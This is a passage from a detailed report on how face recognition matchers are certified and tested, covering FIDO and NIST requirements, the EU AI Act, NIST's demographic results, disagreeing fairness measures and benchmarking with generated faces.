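In June 2026, the US laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the 2025 version of the specification, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, was a working draft in June 2025, and its developers plan to publish it in 2027.

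Injection attacks don't fit well into biometric testing. Hughes, quoted in Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* (2025), says biometrics specialists estimate how often an attack succeeds, whereas IT security specialists ask only whether they got in. The second approach often makes more sense for injection. A mask may work on one try and fail on the next because of the light or the angle, but a program that has defeated an app will probably keep working until the vendor changes the app, and its author can give copies to others.

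### What the certificate covers and what happens after retraining

A FIDO certificate for a device component names the company, the product and its version, the type of biometric data, the test environment, the level, and the versions of the rules. Each tested threshold setting carries a separate fee, so a pass at one setting does not cover another. The vendor lists the permitted hardware variations, such as different thicknesses of glass over a sensor. Any change outside that list requires further certification.

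The certificate does not list a cryptographic hash of the network's weights, so a buyer can't use the certificate to check that a device runs the network the laboratory tested.

The FIDO Alliance requires a "delta certification" when a vendor retrains the matcher, because retraining changes the software's matching performance. If the sensor stays the same, the laboratory can run the new matcher on the samples it collected in the earlier test, as long as the vendor has never received them. Otherwise, the vendor could train the matcher on those samples and pass without making it more accurate for anyone else. If the sensor changes too, the product needs an entirely new certification.

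Reusing samples makes retests much cheaper and gives a fair comparison, because the old and new matchers are tested on the same people. But the policy's entry for such retests mentions only stored data, not new attacks with artefacts, although retraining could change how the product responds to a mask. The retest also uses the same 245 volunteers, so it would almost certainly miss an alteration like the one by Zehavi and colleagues, which affects only chosen people.

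For a software change that does not affect matching, such as compiling the program for a new platform, the vendor only has to submit a written justification. The scheme therefore depends partly on vendors classifying their own changes correctly. For remote identity checks, FIDO staff decide how much retesting a significant update needs, and the certificate expires after three years. Certificates for device components have no listed expiry date.

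Some products also adjust a user's reference after each successful match, to keep up with a growing beard or an ageing face. The laboratory lets the product complete this adjustment and then switches it off before measuring error rates. The results therefore do not show whether the reference could drift towards another person's over months of use.

### What buyers gain from certification

Before FIDO launched the programme, only customers with enough resources could examine a biometric product themselves, and vendors had to prove its performance again for each customer. FF News reported in 2018 that the programme aimed to test a product once for all customers.

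An accredited laboratory is more independent than a vendor's own team. It recruits the volunteers and controls the product during the test, and FIDO staff approve the test plan. FIDO staff also compare the artefacts that different laboratories use, so that a vendor gains little by looking for a more lenient laboratory. Websites can look up a device's certification level automatically and might let a user with a weaker sensor check an account balance but not transfer money.

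The public result is much less detailed than the laboratory's measurements. Two products with false accept rates of one in 13,000 and one in a million can receive the same BioLevel 2+ certificate. The laboratory records the measured rates in a report, but only the vendor may share it. A buyer who wants to compare certified products would need to ask the vendors for these reports, including the results for each type of artefact.

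Even those rates may be too optimistic for everyday use. The volunteers have practised with the product and want it to work, and laboratories do not always have to test in conditions that increase false rejects, such as poor light.

### NIST's limits for American services

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) apply to the online services of US federal agencies. One volume covers identity proofing, which establishes who a new user is, and another covers authentication, which checks returning users. The table compares both volumes with FIDO's highest levels. FIDO sets error rates per transaction and NIST sets them per comparison, so the figures are not exactly equivalent.

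| | FIDO, device component (BioLevel 2+) | FIDO, remote identity check (Level 2) | NIST, identity proofing | NIST, authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accepts or matches | 0.01% | 0.033% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| False rejects or non-matches | 5% | 5% or 7% | 1% | 5% (recommended) |
| Artefacts accepted | 7% for each type | 7% for each type, 4% overall | 7% | 7% (recommended) |
| Differences between groups | Optional test of false rejects | Optional test of false rejects | No group more than 25% worse than average | False match limit applies to every group |
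| Injected video | Not tested | Review of documents | Technical controls required | Sensor checks recommended |

A FIDO certificate for a remote identity check is not enough to show that a service meets NIST's rules for identity proofing. The laboratory tests with 100 volunteers, verifies the false accept rate only down to 0.033%, and allows at least five times as many false rejects as NIST does.

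The requirement on groups is the hardest to verify. If the overall FMR is 0.01%, NIST allows no group defined by sex, age or skin tone to exceed 0.0125%. If a group's true rate is 0.01%, showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.0125% would take more than 400,000 independent comparisons within that group. Dividing FIDO's 245 volunteers equally into three ranges of skin tone would put about 82 people in each range, enough to form 3,321 pairs. At an FMR of 0.01%, those pairs would produce about 0.33 false matches on average. FIDO's optional test for differences between groups avoids this problem by measuring only false rejects, which must stay below 6% in every group.

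Tests on much larger collections, such as NIST's own algorithm tests, can measure these differences better. But NIST also requires identity services to assess performance under conditions similar to actual use. Independent organisations must test the algorithms periodically, and the services must publish at least a summary of the results. For one-to-many searches, the FPIR must not exceed one in 1,000. The test database must also be at least 90% as large as the real one, so that a service cannot test a search on 5,000 faces and then run it on a million.

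NIST's authentication volume relies much less on the biometric comparison. NIST allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the user possesses, partly because the false match rate (FMR) does not account for deliberate impersonation. It bans voice comparison and requires artefact detection for faces. A system without adequate artefact detection must impose a delay after five consecutive failures and switch off biometric sign-in after no more than 50.

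The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned NIST's new guidelines into assessment criteria that include injection detection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats many biometric systems as high-risk, but the main duties for them do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the deadline for high-risk biometric systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a summary by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

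The Act's high-risk list includes remote identification, such as searching for suspects in a crowd, but excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone's face unlock. For high-risk systems, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It sets no maximum FMR or FPIR, but providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also protect the system against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause errors.

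Measuring differences between groups requires sensitive data about the people tested, and privacy law restricts the use of that data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which could make these tests easier.

Before selling a high-risk biometric system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers can do this themselves only if they have fully applied officially recognised standards or specifications. Otherwise, an independent body must examine their quality management and technical documentation.

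The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale, if the provider planned and documented the changes at the original assessment. A remote identification system could therefore update its matcher within those documented limits without being reassessed, whereas FIDO would require a retest for a change that affects matching.

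## NIST's face recognition tests and differences between groups

FIDO's 245 volunteers are too few to show whether a matcher accepts strangers more often in one group than in another. NIST can measure such differences much better because its largest test collections contain photographs of more than a million people. NIST runs the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), which compares matchers from developers around the world and was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023.

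### Testing software without opening it

Developers send NIST compiled software, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read. The software turns NIST's photographs into embeddings and compares them. NIST knows who is in each photograph, so it can count the errors without knowing how the software computed its scores. Grother (2026) calls NIST's tests "black box" benchmarks in the talk *Face Recognition*. Testing this way protects the developers' trade secrets and lets NIST test matchers of any design in the same way.

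The approach also avoids the main obstacle to proving that a matcher is correct, because it doesn't require a specification of a face. But it only measures how the software behaves on NIST's photographs, so it would almost certainly miss an alteration that affects only one person.

Developers never see NIST's test photographs. With a public benchmark such as Labeled Faces in the Wild, they can train on the test photographs, or try hundreds of versions and publish the one that happens to score best. Hiding the photographs prevents training on them and makes it much harder to select a version this way. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) allows one submission per track every four months, so a developer gets about three results a year on each track. Developers can still train on similar photographs from elsewhere, which may make their matchers better at mugshots and visa photographs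 than at other images.

Because NIST keeps its test data secret, outsiders cannot check whether the labels are right. Grother reports that some apparent false matches in a search of 12 million people come from labelling errors, where one person appears under two identities. Others come from twins and siblings.

Grother stresses that the results are not a certification. NIST tests the algorithm a developer submits, without the camera or other parts of a finished product, and the developer may sell a different version.

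### Why NIST fixes the false match rate

Each developer uses its own scale for similarity scores, so NIST cannot apply one threshold to every algorithm. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave the pair 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers score that high on either scale. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but one in 500 pairs of strangers scores that high on NEC's scale, so the algorithm failed to match the photographs.

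NIST finds the threshold at which each algorithm has a chosen false match rate, and reports the false non-match rate at that threshold. This allows the algorithms to be compared, but the false match rate holds only for images like those used to set the threshold. Grother shows that the false match rate can rise when people turn their heads, and that shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels can give two strangers a high score. If an operator takes a threshold from clear portraits and applies it to distant faces in security video, the system may produce many more false matches than planned.

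### One-to-one results in October 2026

Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the tests, summarises NIST's results as of 19 October 2026 on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. NIST's table listed one algorithm for each of 451 developers. The last three columns below give the FNMR of the best algorithm, the median algorithm and Neurotechnology's algorithm.

| Photographs compared | FMR | Best | Median | Neurotechnology |
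|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% | 0.23% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in a million | 0.14% | 0.78% | 0.19% |
| The same, with heads turned at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in a million | 0.24% | 3.85% | 0.96% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in a million | 0.28% | 4.70% | 0.35% |
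| Border photograph and kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% | 3.78% |

The type of image often affects error rates more than the choice between leading algorithms. The best algorithm would reject 14 of 10,000 genuine travellers when comparing visa and border photographs, but 334 when comparing border and kiosk photographs, even though the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches. Kiosks take pictures without an operator, often from above, and sometimes cut off part of the face.

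Difficult images also separate the algorithms more clearly. Turning the head by 45 degrees multiplies the median FNMR by about five but the best FNMR by only 1.7. Neurotechnology's algorithm almost matches the best on mugshots but rejects four times as many genuine pairs when heads are turned. A buyer who uses the mugshot ranking to pick an algorithm for a self-service gate could therefore choose badly.

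On easier images, algorithms with different ranks can have very similar error rates. On mugshots, Neurotechnology makes two more errors per 10,000 genuine pairs than the leader. The best results have barely changed since March 2023, when the lowest FNMR was 0.21% for mugshots and 0.31% for turned heads. According to Grother, the remaining errors mostly involve very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries.

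The differences are larger further down the table. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that Iris ID's first entry had an FNMR of 1.08% on border photographs, which placed it 112th among more than 350 algorithms, its highest place in any category. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leaders also changed in the September 2026 update.

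### Searching up to 12 million people

NIST's search tests use databases of 1.6 million or 12 million people. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* lists the image combinations, which include searching mugshots with webcam or profile pictures, and visa photographs with border or kiosk pictures. In some tests the software uses no threshold and returns a fixed number of candidates, and NIST counts how often the right person is not ranked first. This measure suits searches in which a detective will examine every candidate. In other tests, NIST sets a threshold and also measures the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which matters for systems that raise alarms automatically.

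IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of the search scenarios, including searches of mugshots of 12 million people and searches that compared border pictures with visa photographs. It also reported that its errors in the visa test had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The announcement gives no error rates, but the lead was probably small, since *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes the gaps between developers as narrowing. A month later, TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose rapidly on the same leaderboard (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*).

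In October 2026, NIST began requiring new entrants to its search test to first reach a minimum accuracy in the one-to-one test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). By 2019, NIST was already asking developers to show "high accuracy" in one-to-one comparisons before entering (*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2019). The rule keeps weak matchers out of tests with millions of references, but it also means the search results cover a selected group of developers rather than everyone who sells face search.

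To show how capable these systems have become, Grother placed his own 2004 portrait in a database of 12 million people and searched for it with other photographs. In 2026, the photographs that returned him first with a high score included a full profile taken ten years after the portrait. He says that a leading recent algorithm will succeed "100% of the time" if the database contains a sufficiently recent picture of the person and the search image is unmanipulated and reasonably clear. Many pictures from crime scenes would not meet these conditions. The claim also covers only searches for people who are in the database, and does not address the risk of wrongly returning a stranger.

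### What NIST found about groups

In December 2019, NIST published *Demographic Effects*, a study of how error rates vary with sex, age, and race or country of birth. NIST reported in its announcement that most of the algorithms had different error rates for different groups. False match rates were higher for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the oldest and youngest people, although the size of the differences varied greatly between algorithms.

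The US security industry's trade association replied that the absolute error rates were low (SIA, 2020). Only four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had an FMR above 1% for any group. This is a reasonable point for a phone, since a tenfold increase from one in a million is still only one in 100,000. Low error rates are much less reassuring for a search of a large database.

The figures Grother presented in June 2026 still show large differences between groups. One example is an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023, with a single threshold set for an overall FMR of about one in 33,000. When NIST compared people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the FMR was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. Country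 of birth explains only part of this difference, because the highest rate marked on Grother's chart for men aged 20 to 35 was about one in 1,550.

Those figures are for one algorithm, now three years old, and newer ones may do better. IDEMIA Public Security says its 2026 entry is in the "top tier" for fairness in the FPIR, again without giving figures. But Singal's September report on the one-to-one tests describes demographic disparities as persistent across the field.

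Searches show similar differences. Grother set each algorithm's threshold so that about one in 500 searches for Eastern European women who were not in the database returned a false match. At that threshold, one algorithm returned an East Asian woman in about one in 16 searches for other East Asian women. The corresponding rate for Eastern European men was about one in 1,300.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives different causes for the two types of error. False matches occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar, even when the photographs are perfect. A matcher may give systematically higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group, for example because its training pictures included too few people from that group. Grother's observation that some Chinese algorithms have low FMRs on Chinese faces fits this explanation.

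False non-matches depend more on the photograph. Poor lighting can leave dark skin underexposed or light skin overexposed, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Better lighting or an adjustable camera may help more than a new matcher. Ageing also affects groups differently. When searching a database of 1.6 million people, a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm failed to find 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men who had been enrolled as young teenagers ten years earlier. Among adults, however, Grother found that men were generally easier to recognise than women.

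### How a good average hides a tenfold difference

Suppose 90% of a population belongs to group A and 10% to group B. At one threshold for everybody, the FMR is 0.001% for two people from A and 0.01% for two people from B. To keep the example simple, suppose that nobody from A ever matches anybody from B. A tester who compares a million random pairs of strangers can then expect these results:

| Pair | Comparisons | FMR | False matches |
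|---|---|---|---|
| Both from A | 810,000 | 0.001% | 8.1 |
| Both from B | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0 |
| One from each | 180,000 | 0% | 0 |
| All pairs | 1,000,000 | 0.00091% | 9.1 |

The overall FMR is lower than the rate in either group because it includes many easy comparisons between people in different groups. This may also explain why all three rates for the Innovatrics algorithm were higher than its overall FMR. Many of NIST's one-to-one tests exclude pairs of different sexes, which removes some of the easy comparisons but leaves those between people of different ages and origins.

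In a search, the effect also depends on who is in the database. If the matcher compares the new photograph with each reference independently, a watch list of 1,000 people gives the following FPIRs:

| People on the watch list | FPIR for a stranger from A | FPIR for a stranger from B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 from A, 100 from B | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 500 from each | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 from A, 900 from B | 0.1% | 8.6% |

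The same matcher at the same threshold could therefore look almost fair in one city but, in another city, produce 86 times as many false alarms for one group as for the other. Grother gives a more extreme example, in which one group makes up a fifth of a database of 100,000 people but has an FMR 100 times as high as the other group's. If 1,000 strangers from each group pass the camera, the group with the higher FMR receives about 200 false alarms and the other about 8.

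These calculations do not apply to every product. NIST warns that some search algorithms do more than repeat a one-to-one comparison, and Grother says that the FPIR of some stays roughly constant as the database grows. For these algorithms, the operator has to measure differences between groups in actual searches.

### Fairness measures that disagree

NIST's demographic table divides people into 50 groups, using five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. Few buyers will read 50 error rates for every algorithm, so NIST also reduces them to summary measures. Two of the simplest are

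worst-to-best ratio = highest group FMR / lowest group FMR

worst-to-average ratio = highest group FMR / mean of the group FMRs

Both ratios equal 1 if all groups have the same FMR. For groups A and B, the worst-to-best ratio is 10, but the worst-to-average ratio is only 0.01/0.0055, or about 1.8. With two groups, the worst-to-average ratio can never exceed 2. Dividing the worst FMR by the overall FMR of 0.00091%, instead of by the mean of the two groups, would give 11. A rule that limits how far any group may be from "the average", like NIST's 25% limit for identity proofing, therefore has to specify which average applies.

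The measures can also rank two matchers in opposite orders. Suppose matcher P has FMRs of 1, 13, 13 and 13 per million for four groups, and matcher Q has 6, 6, 6 and 22, so both average 10. The table applies these two ratios and three other measures based on NIST's list. The geometric mean of four rates is the fourth root of their product.

| Measure (lower is fairer) | Matcher P | Matcher Q | Fairer matcher |
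|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-to-best ratio | 13 | 3.7 | Q |
| Worst-to-average ratio | 1.3 | 2.2 | P |
| Worst rate divided by the geometric mean | 1.9 | 2.6 | P |
| Average difference between two groups, divided by the mean | 0.6 | 0.8 | P |
| Average distance from the geometric mean, in powers of ten | 0.42 | 0.21 | Q |

P has a bad worst-to-best ratio because its false match rate is unusually low for one group, although no group's rate is far above the average. Q's rate is similar for three groups and almost four times as high for the fourth. Someone who worries most about the worst-treated group would probably choose P, but a certifier that uses the worst-to-best ratio would choose Q.

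*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports that Fime, a company that tests biometric products, and its academic partners found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. This makes claims such as "top tier in fairness" hard to interpret unless the developer names the measure. A developer could calculate several and advertise the most flattering.

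All five measures also leave out the absolute level of error. A matcher with an FMR of 30 in a million for every group would get a perfect result on each of them, yet every group would be worse off than with P or Q. The worst-to-best ratio also depends on only the two most extreme of the 50 groups. Estimated rates for small groups have wide confidence intervals, so the ratio would usually exceed 1 even if the true rates were equal, and it has no finite value if the best group has no false matches. Publishing the rate for each group, with the number of people tested, avoids most of these problems.

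### Thresholds, training and the choice of algorithm

An operator could set a separate threshold for each group. In the example with groups A and B, raising the threshold only for B until its FMR fell to 0.001% would make the two rates equal without affecting anyone in A. But the matcher would then probably reject more genuine users from B, replacing the difference in false matches with one in false non-matches.

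The system would also have to determine which group each person belongs to. A passport states its holder's age, sex and nationality, but a shop's camera system would have to estimate these from the face, and a wrong estimate would lead it to apply the wrong threshold. An impostor might try to pass as a member of the group with the more lenient threshold. Many people would object to an official system that treats them differently by race, even if it did so to equalise errors. The methods of Inuma and colleagues and of Khazem avoid group labels by adjusting the decision according to how closely each image resembles those of a sample of other people. They can help only if that sample includes enough people from the affected groups.

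Raising the threshold for everyone needs no labels, and Grother recommends it to control false positives. Cutting the Innovatrics algorithm's FMR for Nigerian women over 65 from one in 72 to one in 10,000 is a reduction by a factor of about 140. If every group's rate fell by the same factor, the rate for young Polish men would drop to about one in 2.2 million, and the ratio between the two groups would stay the same. Everyone would also be more likely to be wrongly rejected. This may be acceptable with the best matchers and good photographs, since the leading algorithm rejects only 0.14% of genuine visa and border pairs at an FMR of one in a million. On kiosk photographs, the leading algorithm rejects 3.34% even at an FMR of one in 100,000.

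Retraining addresses the cause when the training pictures contained too few people from a group. It can lower that group's FMR without making the threshold stricter for others, but it needs many more photographs of people who may not want to supply them. It may also change other groups' error rates, so the developer has to test every group again. If two faces are very similar, more training pictures may not be enough. Apple warns that the chance of a false match with Face ID is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed.

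Most operators cannot retrain a commercial matcher. Grother advises them to avoid algorithms whose false positive rates vary widely between groups, or to ask the developer to fix the problem. He also advises recording false positives in use and finding out who is matching whom, because an operator's own database and cameras may produce differences that NIST's photographs do not.

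## Testing matchers with generated faces

NIST's tests show that many matchers make more errors with some groups than with others, but they rarely show why. In collected photographs, skin tone often varies with lighting, age and camera. Suppose a matcher rejects 1% of genuine pairs in good light and 5% in poor light, whatever the person's skin tone. If 10% of group A's photographs and 50% of group B's have poor light, the FNMR is 1.4% for A and 3% for B. People in B are rejected about twice as often, only because more of their photographs have poor light.

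*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in programs that classify faces as male or female. An earlier study tested such programs on portraits of members of six national parliaments and found the most errors for dark-skinned women. But almost no light-skinned women in those portraits had short hair, so skin tone and hair length varied together. Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces in which they could change each attribute separately. Their experiment linked errors to gender, hair length, age and facial hair, whereas the usual method linked them to gender and skin tone.

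Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) extended this approach to matchers in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. A tester must know whether two pictures show the same person to count a matcher's errors. Because generated faces don't belong to real people, the researchers asked people to judge this.

### Changing one attribute at a time

The experiment used EG3D, an image generator that can show a face from different angles. Like Pérez and colleagues in their attacks, the researchers altered faces by moving along directions in the generator's internal space. They proceeded as follows:

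1. They generated 1,000 random faces and made six versions of each: a man and a woman who looked Black, East Asian or white. From these they kept 100 realistic and varied sets, or 600 faces, each meant to be a separate person.
2. They changed each face's pose, lighting, age or expression, one at a time. This gave 17 pictures per person and 10,200 in total.
3. They paired each original face with altered pictures of the same person (12,000 pairs) and of three other people of the same race and gender (36,000 pairs).
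4. Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different".
5. They ran three matchers on the pairs and compared the error rates between groups.

The judges gave 432,000 answers about pairs and 123,000 about single pictures, including how old each face looked and whether it seemed fake. Removing the most obviously fake faces left 47,088 pairs.

To decide whether a pair showed one person, they dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five. On a scale from 0 (likely same) to 1 (likely different), an average of 0.3 or less counted as the same person. For example, two answers of "likely same", two of "possibly same" and one of "not sure" average 0.2, so that pair would count as the same person. Cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.4 gave much the same results.

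The three matchers were public research networks. Matcher 1 used a training method called SphereFace, and matchers 2 and 3 used ArcFace with different collections of photographs.

| What changed between the pictures | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | All three matchers had clear racial differences; matcher 3 was much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Mostly small; matcher 2 was worse on Black and East Asian women |
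| Expression | All three were best on white men |
| Age | All three were worst on Black men; matcher 1 was clearly better on white faces |

Overall, all three matchers made the fewest errors on white faces. Every group received the same changes, so worse photography of one group cannot explain the gap. Differences between men and women were less consistent. Pose and expression affected the matchers more than age and lighting did.

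The results do not extend to the strict thresholds that phones and border gates use. Each group had 100 generated people and about 6,000 impostor comparisons, which would produce only 0.6 false matches on average at an FMR of 0.01%. The matchers are also several years old, and none was a commercial product.

### When the judges may be wrong

Liang and colleagues note that leading matchers outperform even expert face examiners. So when a matcher disagrees with nine untrained judges about a difficult pair, the judges may be wrong, but the experiment counts the disagreement as the matcher's error. With real photographs, a tester could check who was in them.

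People also tend to recognise faces from their own group better. The researchers could not ensure that the judges came from different parts of the world, but they found no sign that the answers differed by group. They describe the judges as consistent, although the typical spread of answers was about 0.3, more than one step on the five-point scale.

Like the one Pérez and colleagues used, the generator sometimes changed attributes other than the intended one, and it gave some men hairstyles more typical of women. Changing a face's apparent race also alters many features at once, so the experiment cannot show whether skin tone, face shape or something else caused the extra errors.

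A generator's training pictures can cause a more serious problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the generator they used, StyleGAN2, tended to produce white-looking faces because most of the faces in its training collection were white-looking. A generator trained on few Black faces might produce Black faces that are too similar to one another. A matcher would then confuse generated Black strangers more often than real ones, and testers would wrongly blame the matcher. Human judges can catch some of these cases, but only if they notice that two supposed strangers look like one person.

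### Later experiments

In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) combined two kinds of image generator to vary pose, lighting and expression separately. They made 10,000 pictures of 1,000 generated people in five groups and tested three matchers. They attribute 42% of the remaining difference between groups to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. This conflicts with the earlier experiment, in which groups differed little when lighting changed and much more when pose changed.

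The two experiments used different generators, lighting and matchers, any of which could explain the disagreement. The newer result is also less well supported. Reaj and colleagues do not explain how they derived the percentages, and some of their numbers are inconsistent. They say that ArcFace's acceptance rates for genuine pairs differed by 6.3 percentage points between the best and worst groups, but the rates they list range from 93.8% to 98.2%, a difference of 4.4 points. They used a face recognition network to keep each person's identity constant, and they do not report any human judgments on whether two pictures showed the same person.

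*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instead starts from real photographs and uses an image editor to change the apparent race and gender of a face while keeping the background, clothing, pose and expression the same. The study tests AI models that answer questions about pictures, for example by asking them to compare the likely income of two versions of one person. Editing real photographs avoids many differences between generated and real scenes, but it requires photographs of real people.

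### Tests that need no labels

Metamorphic testing avoids the need for judges by checking how a program's outputs relate to each other. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), first issued as a report in 1998, proposed it as a way to create new tests without knowing the correct outputs. *Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the sine function as an example. A tester may not know the sine of 1.1, but does know that sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). If a program's answers for 1.1 and π − 1.1 differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) applies the method to programs that locate people's limbs in pictures, where labelling the correct positions by hand is expensive.

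Here are three relations for a face matcher:

| Relation | Type | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the two pictures leaves the score unchanged | Exact for a cosine matcher | A bug in the code |
| Making one picture 5% brighter leaves the decision unchanged | Judgement | Too much sensitivity to light, or a score close to the threshold |
| Adding glasses to one picture leaves the decision unchanged | Judgement | Too much reliance on the area around the eyes, or a bad edit |

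The first relation follows from the formula for the cosine score, because x · y equals y · x. The other two require someone to decide which changes should not matter. Zhu and colleagues point out that the rule about glasses would not suit a passport gate where travellers must take them off.

Even a good matcher will sometimes break the brightness rule. If a pair scores 0.351 and the threshold is 0.35, a tiny change can reverse the decision. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) treats any change in the category of the search results as a fault. For a matcher, it makes more sense to count how often decisions change and examine the changed pairs whose original scores were far from the threshold.

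Zhu and colleagues tried the method on four face recognition systems: Tencent, Baidu, Face++ and SeetaFace. They made 13 edits to each of 200 photographs, such as adding glasses or changing the hair colour, and expected a similarity score of at least 80 out of 100 between the original and each edited version. Average scores ranged from about 80 for SeetaFace to 99.7 for Tencent. These averages had a correlation of 0.99 with the systems' average scores on real photographs, but a correlation based on four systems is weak evidence. As in NIST's tests, scores from different developers are also not directly comparable.

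Some of the edits are also questionable. One turns a woman into a man, and it is not obvious that a matcher should still treat the two pictures as the same person. Zhu and colleagues took the high scores as evidence that the edited pictures were valid tests. This reasoning is circular, because a matcher that gave every pair a score of 100 would make any edit look valid.

That matcher would satisfy all three relations in the table, just as it would pass a robustness check. *Morphy* (2019), which describes a tool for automating such tests, adds the rule that a matcher that can distinguish two people in the original pictures should still do so after the edits. A matcher that accepts everybody passes this test too. Metamorphic tests therefore cannot replace measuring the FMR and FNMR. Their main advantage is that a border agency could run them on pictures from its own cameras without knowing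 who is in them.

### Ranking matchers on generated faces

Generated faces could also replace real ones in ordinary benchmarks. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran 24 face networks on 12 generated collections and 7 real benchmarks, then correlated the resulting rankings of the networks. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

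The two best collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the real benchmarks across four error measures. Two collections designed for benchmarking did far worse. SynMulti-PIE scored 0.03, so its rankings were almost unrelated to the real ones, and ControlFace10k scored −0.52. Pictures of different people in ControlFace10k look too similar, and some pictures of the same person in SynMulti-PIE differ too much for any reasonable matcher to recognise.

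A test that ranks matchers well can still give unrealistic error rates. With thresholds set for an FMR of 0.1%, the FNMRs on MorphFace and Vec2Face differed from those on the real benchmarks by 12 and 11 percentage points on average. Rankings on generated and real faces also agreed less when the threshold allowed no false matches, although rankings on the real benchmarks differed from each other about as much at that threshold. Each generated test had only 3,000 impostor pairs, too few to measure an FMR of 0.01%. Some of the 24 networks had been trained on pictures from generators in the test, including Vec2Face, and this training may have improved their results on those collections.

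### Thresholds for real travellers

Setting a threshold requires realistic scores as well as a correct ranking. Apila found that thresholds transferred badly between two collections of generated faces, and also tested them on two collections of real photographs. One contains controlled frontal portraits of 994 people, similar to passport pictures, and the other contains frontal pictures of 500 people with varied lighting and expressions. The table shows the results for thresholds set on FLUXSyn-ID, the larger generated collection.

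| Target FMR | Actual FMR, controlled portraits | FNMR, controlled portraits | Actual FMR, varied photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0007% | 0% | 0.0005% |
| 0.05% | 0.0005% | 0% | 0.0002% |
| 0.01% | 0.0003% | 0.03% | below 0.0002% |
| 0.001% | below 0.0002% | 0.22% | below 0.0002% |

At a target of 0.1%, the actual FMR was about 140 times lower than intended on the controlled portraits and 200 times lower on the varied photographs. At 0.05%, the target for the EU's central border system, it was 100 and 250 times lower, respectively.

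The likely reason is that the generated strangers resembled each other too much. Pairs of them averaged a similarity score of 0.107 in FLUXSyn-ID and 0.199 in SynMulti-PIE, compared with 0.015 in both real collections. A threshold strict enough to separate generated strangers is therefore stricter than necessary for real ones.

At the FLUXSyn-ID thresholds, the matchers still rejected almost no genuine pairs of controlled portraits. At the SynMulti-PIE thresholds, they rejected between 0.3% and 5.9% of those pairs, and up to 68% of genuine pairs of varied photographs. The matchers also ranked differently on SynMulti-PIE than on real photographs, so a border agency could have spotted the problem by first comparing the two rankings for several matchers.

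A matcher with a very low FMR can still accept morphs, pictures that blend two people's faces so that both can use one passport. Apila tested 2,175 morphs. At the FLUXSyn-ID threshold for a target of 0.1%, 73% matched both people, even though fewer than one in 100,000 pairs of real strangers matched. At the stricter SynMulti-PIE threshold, 14% matched both. An agency that lowered its threshold because it was too strict for ordinary travellers would therefore also let more morphs through.

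### How many different people a generator can make

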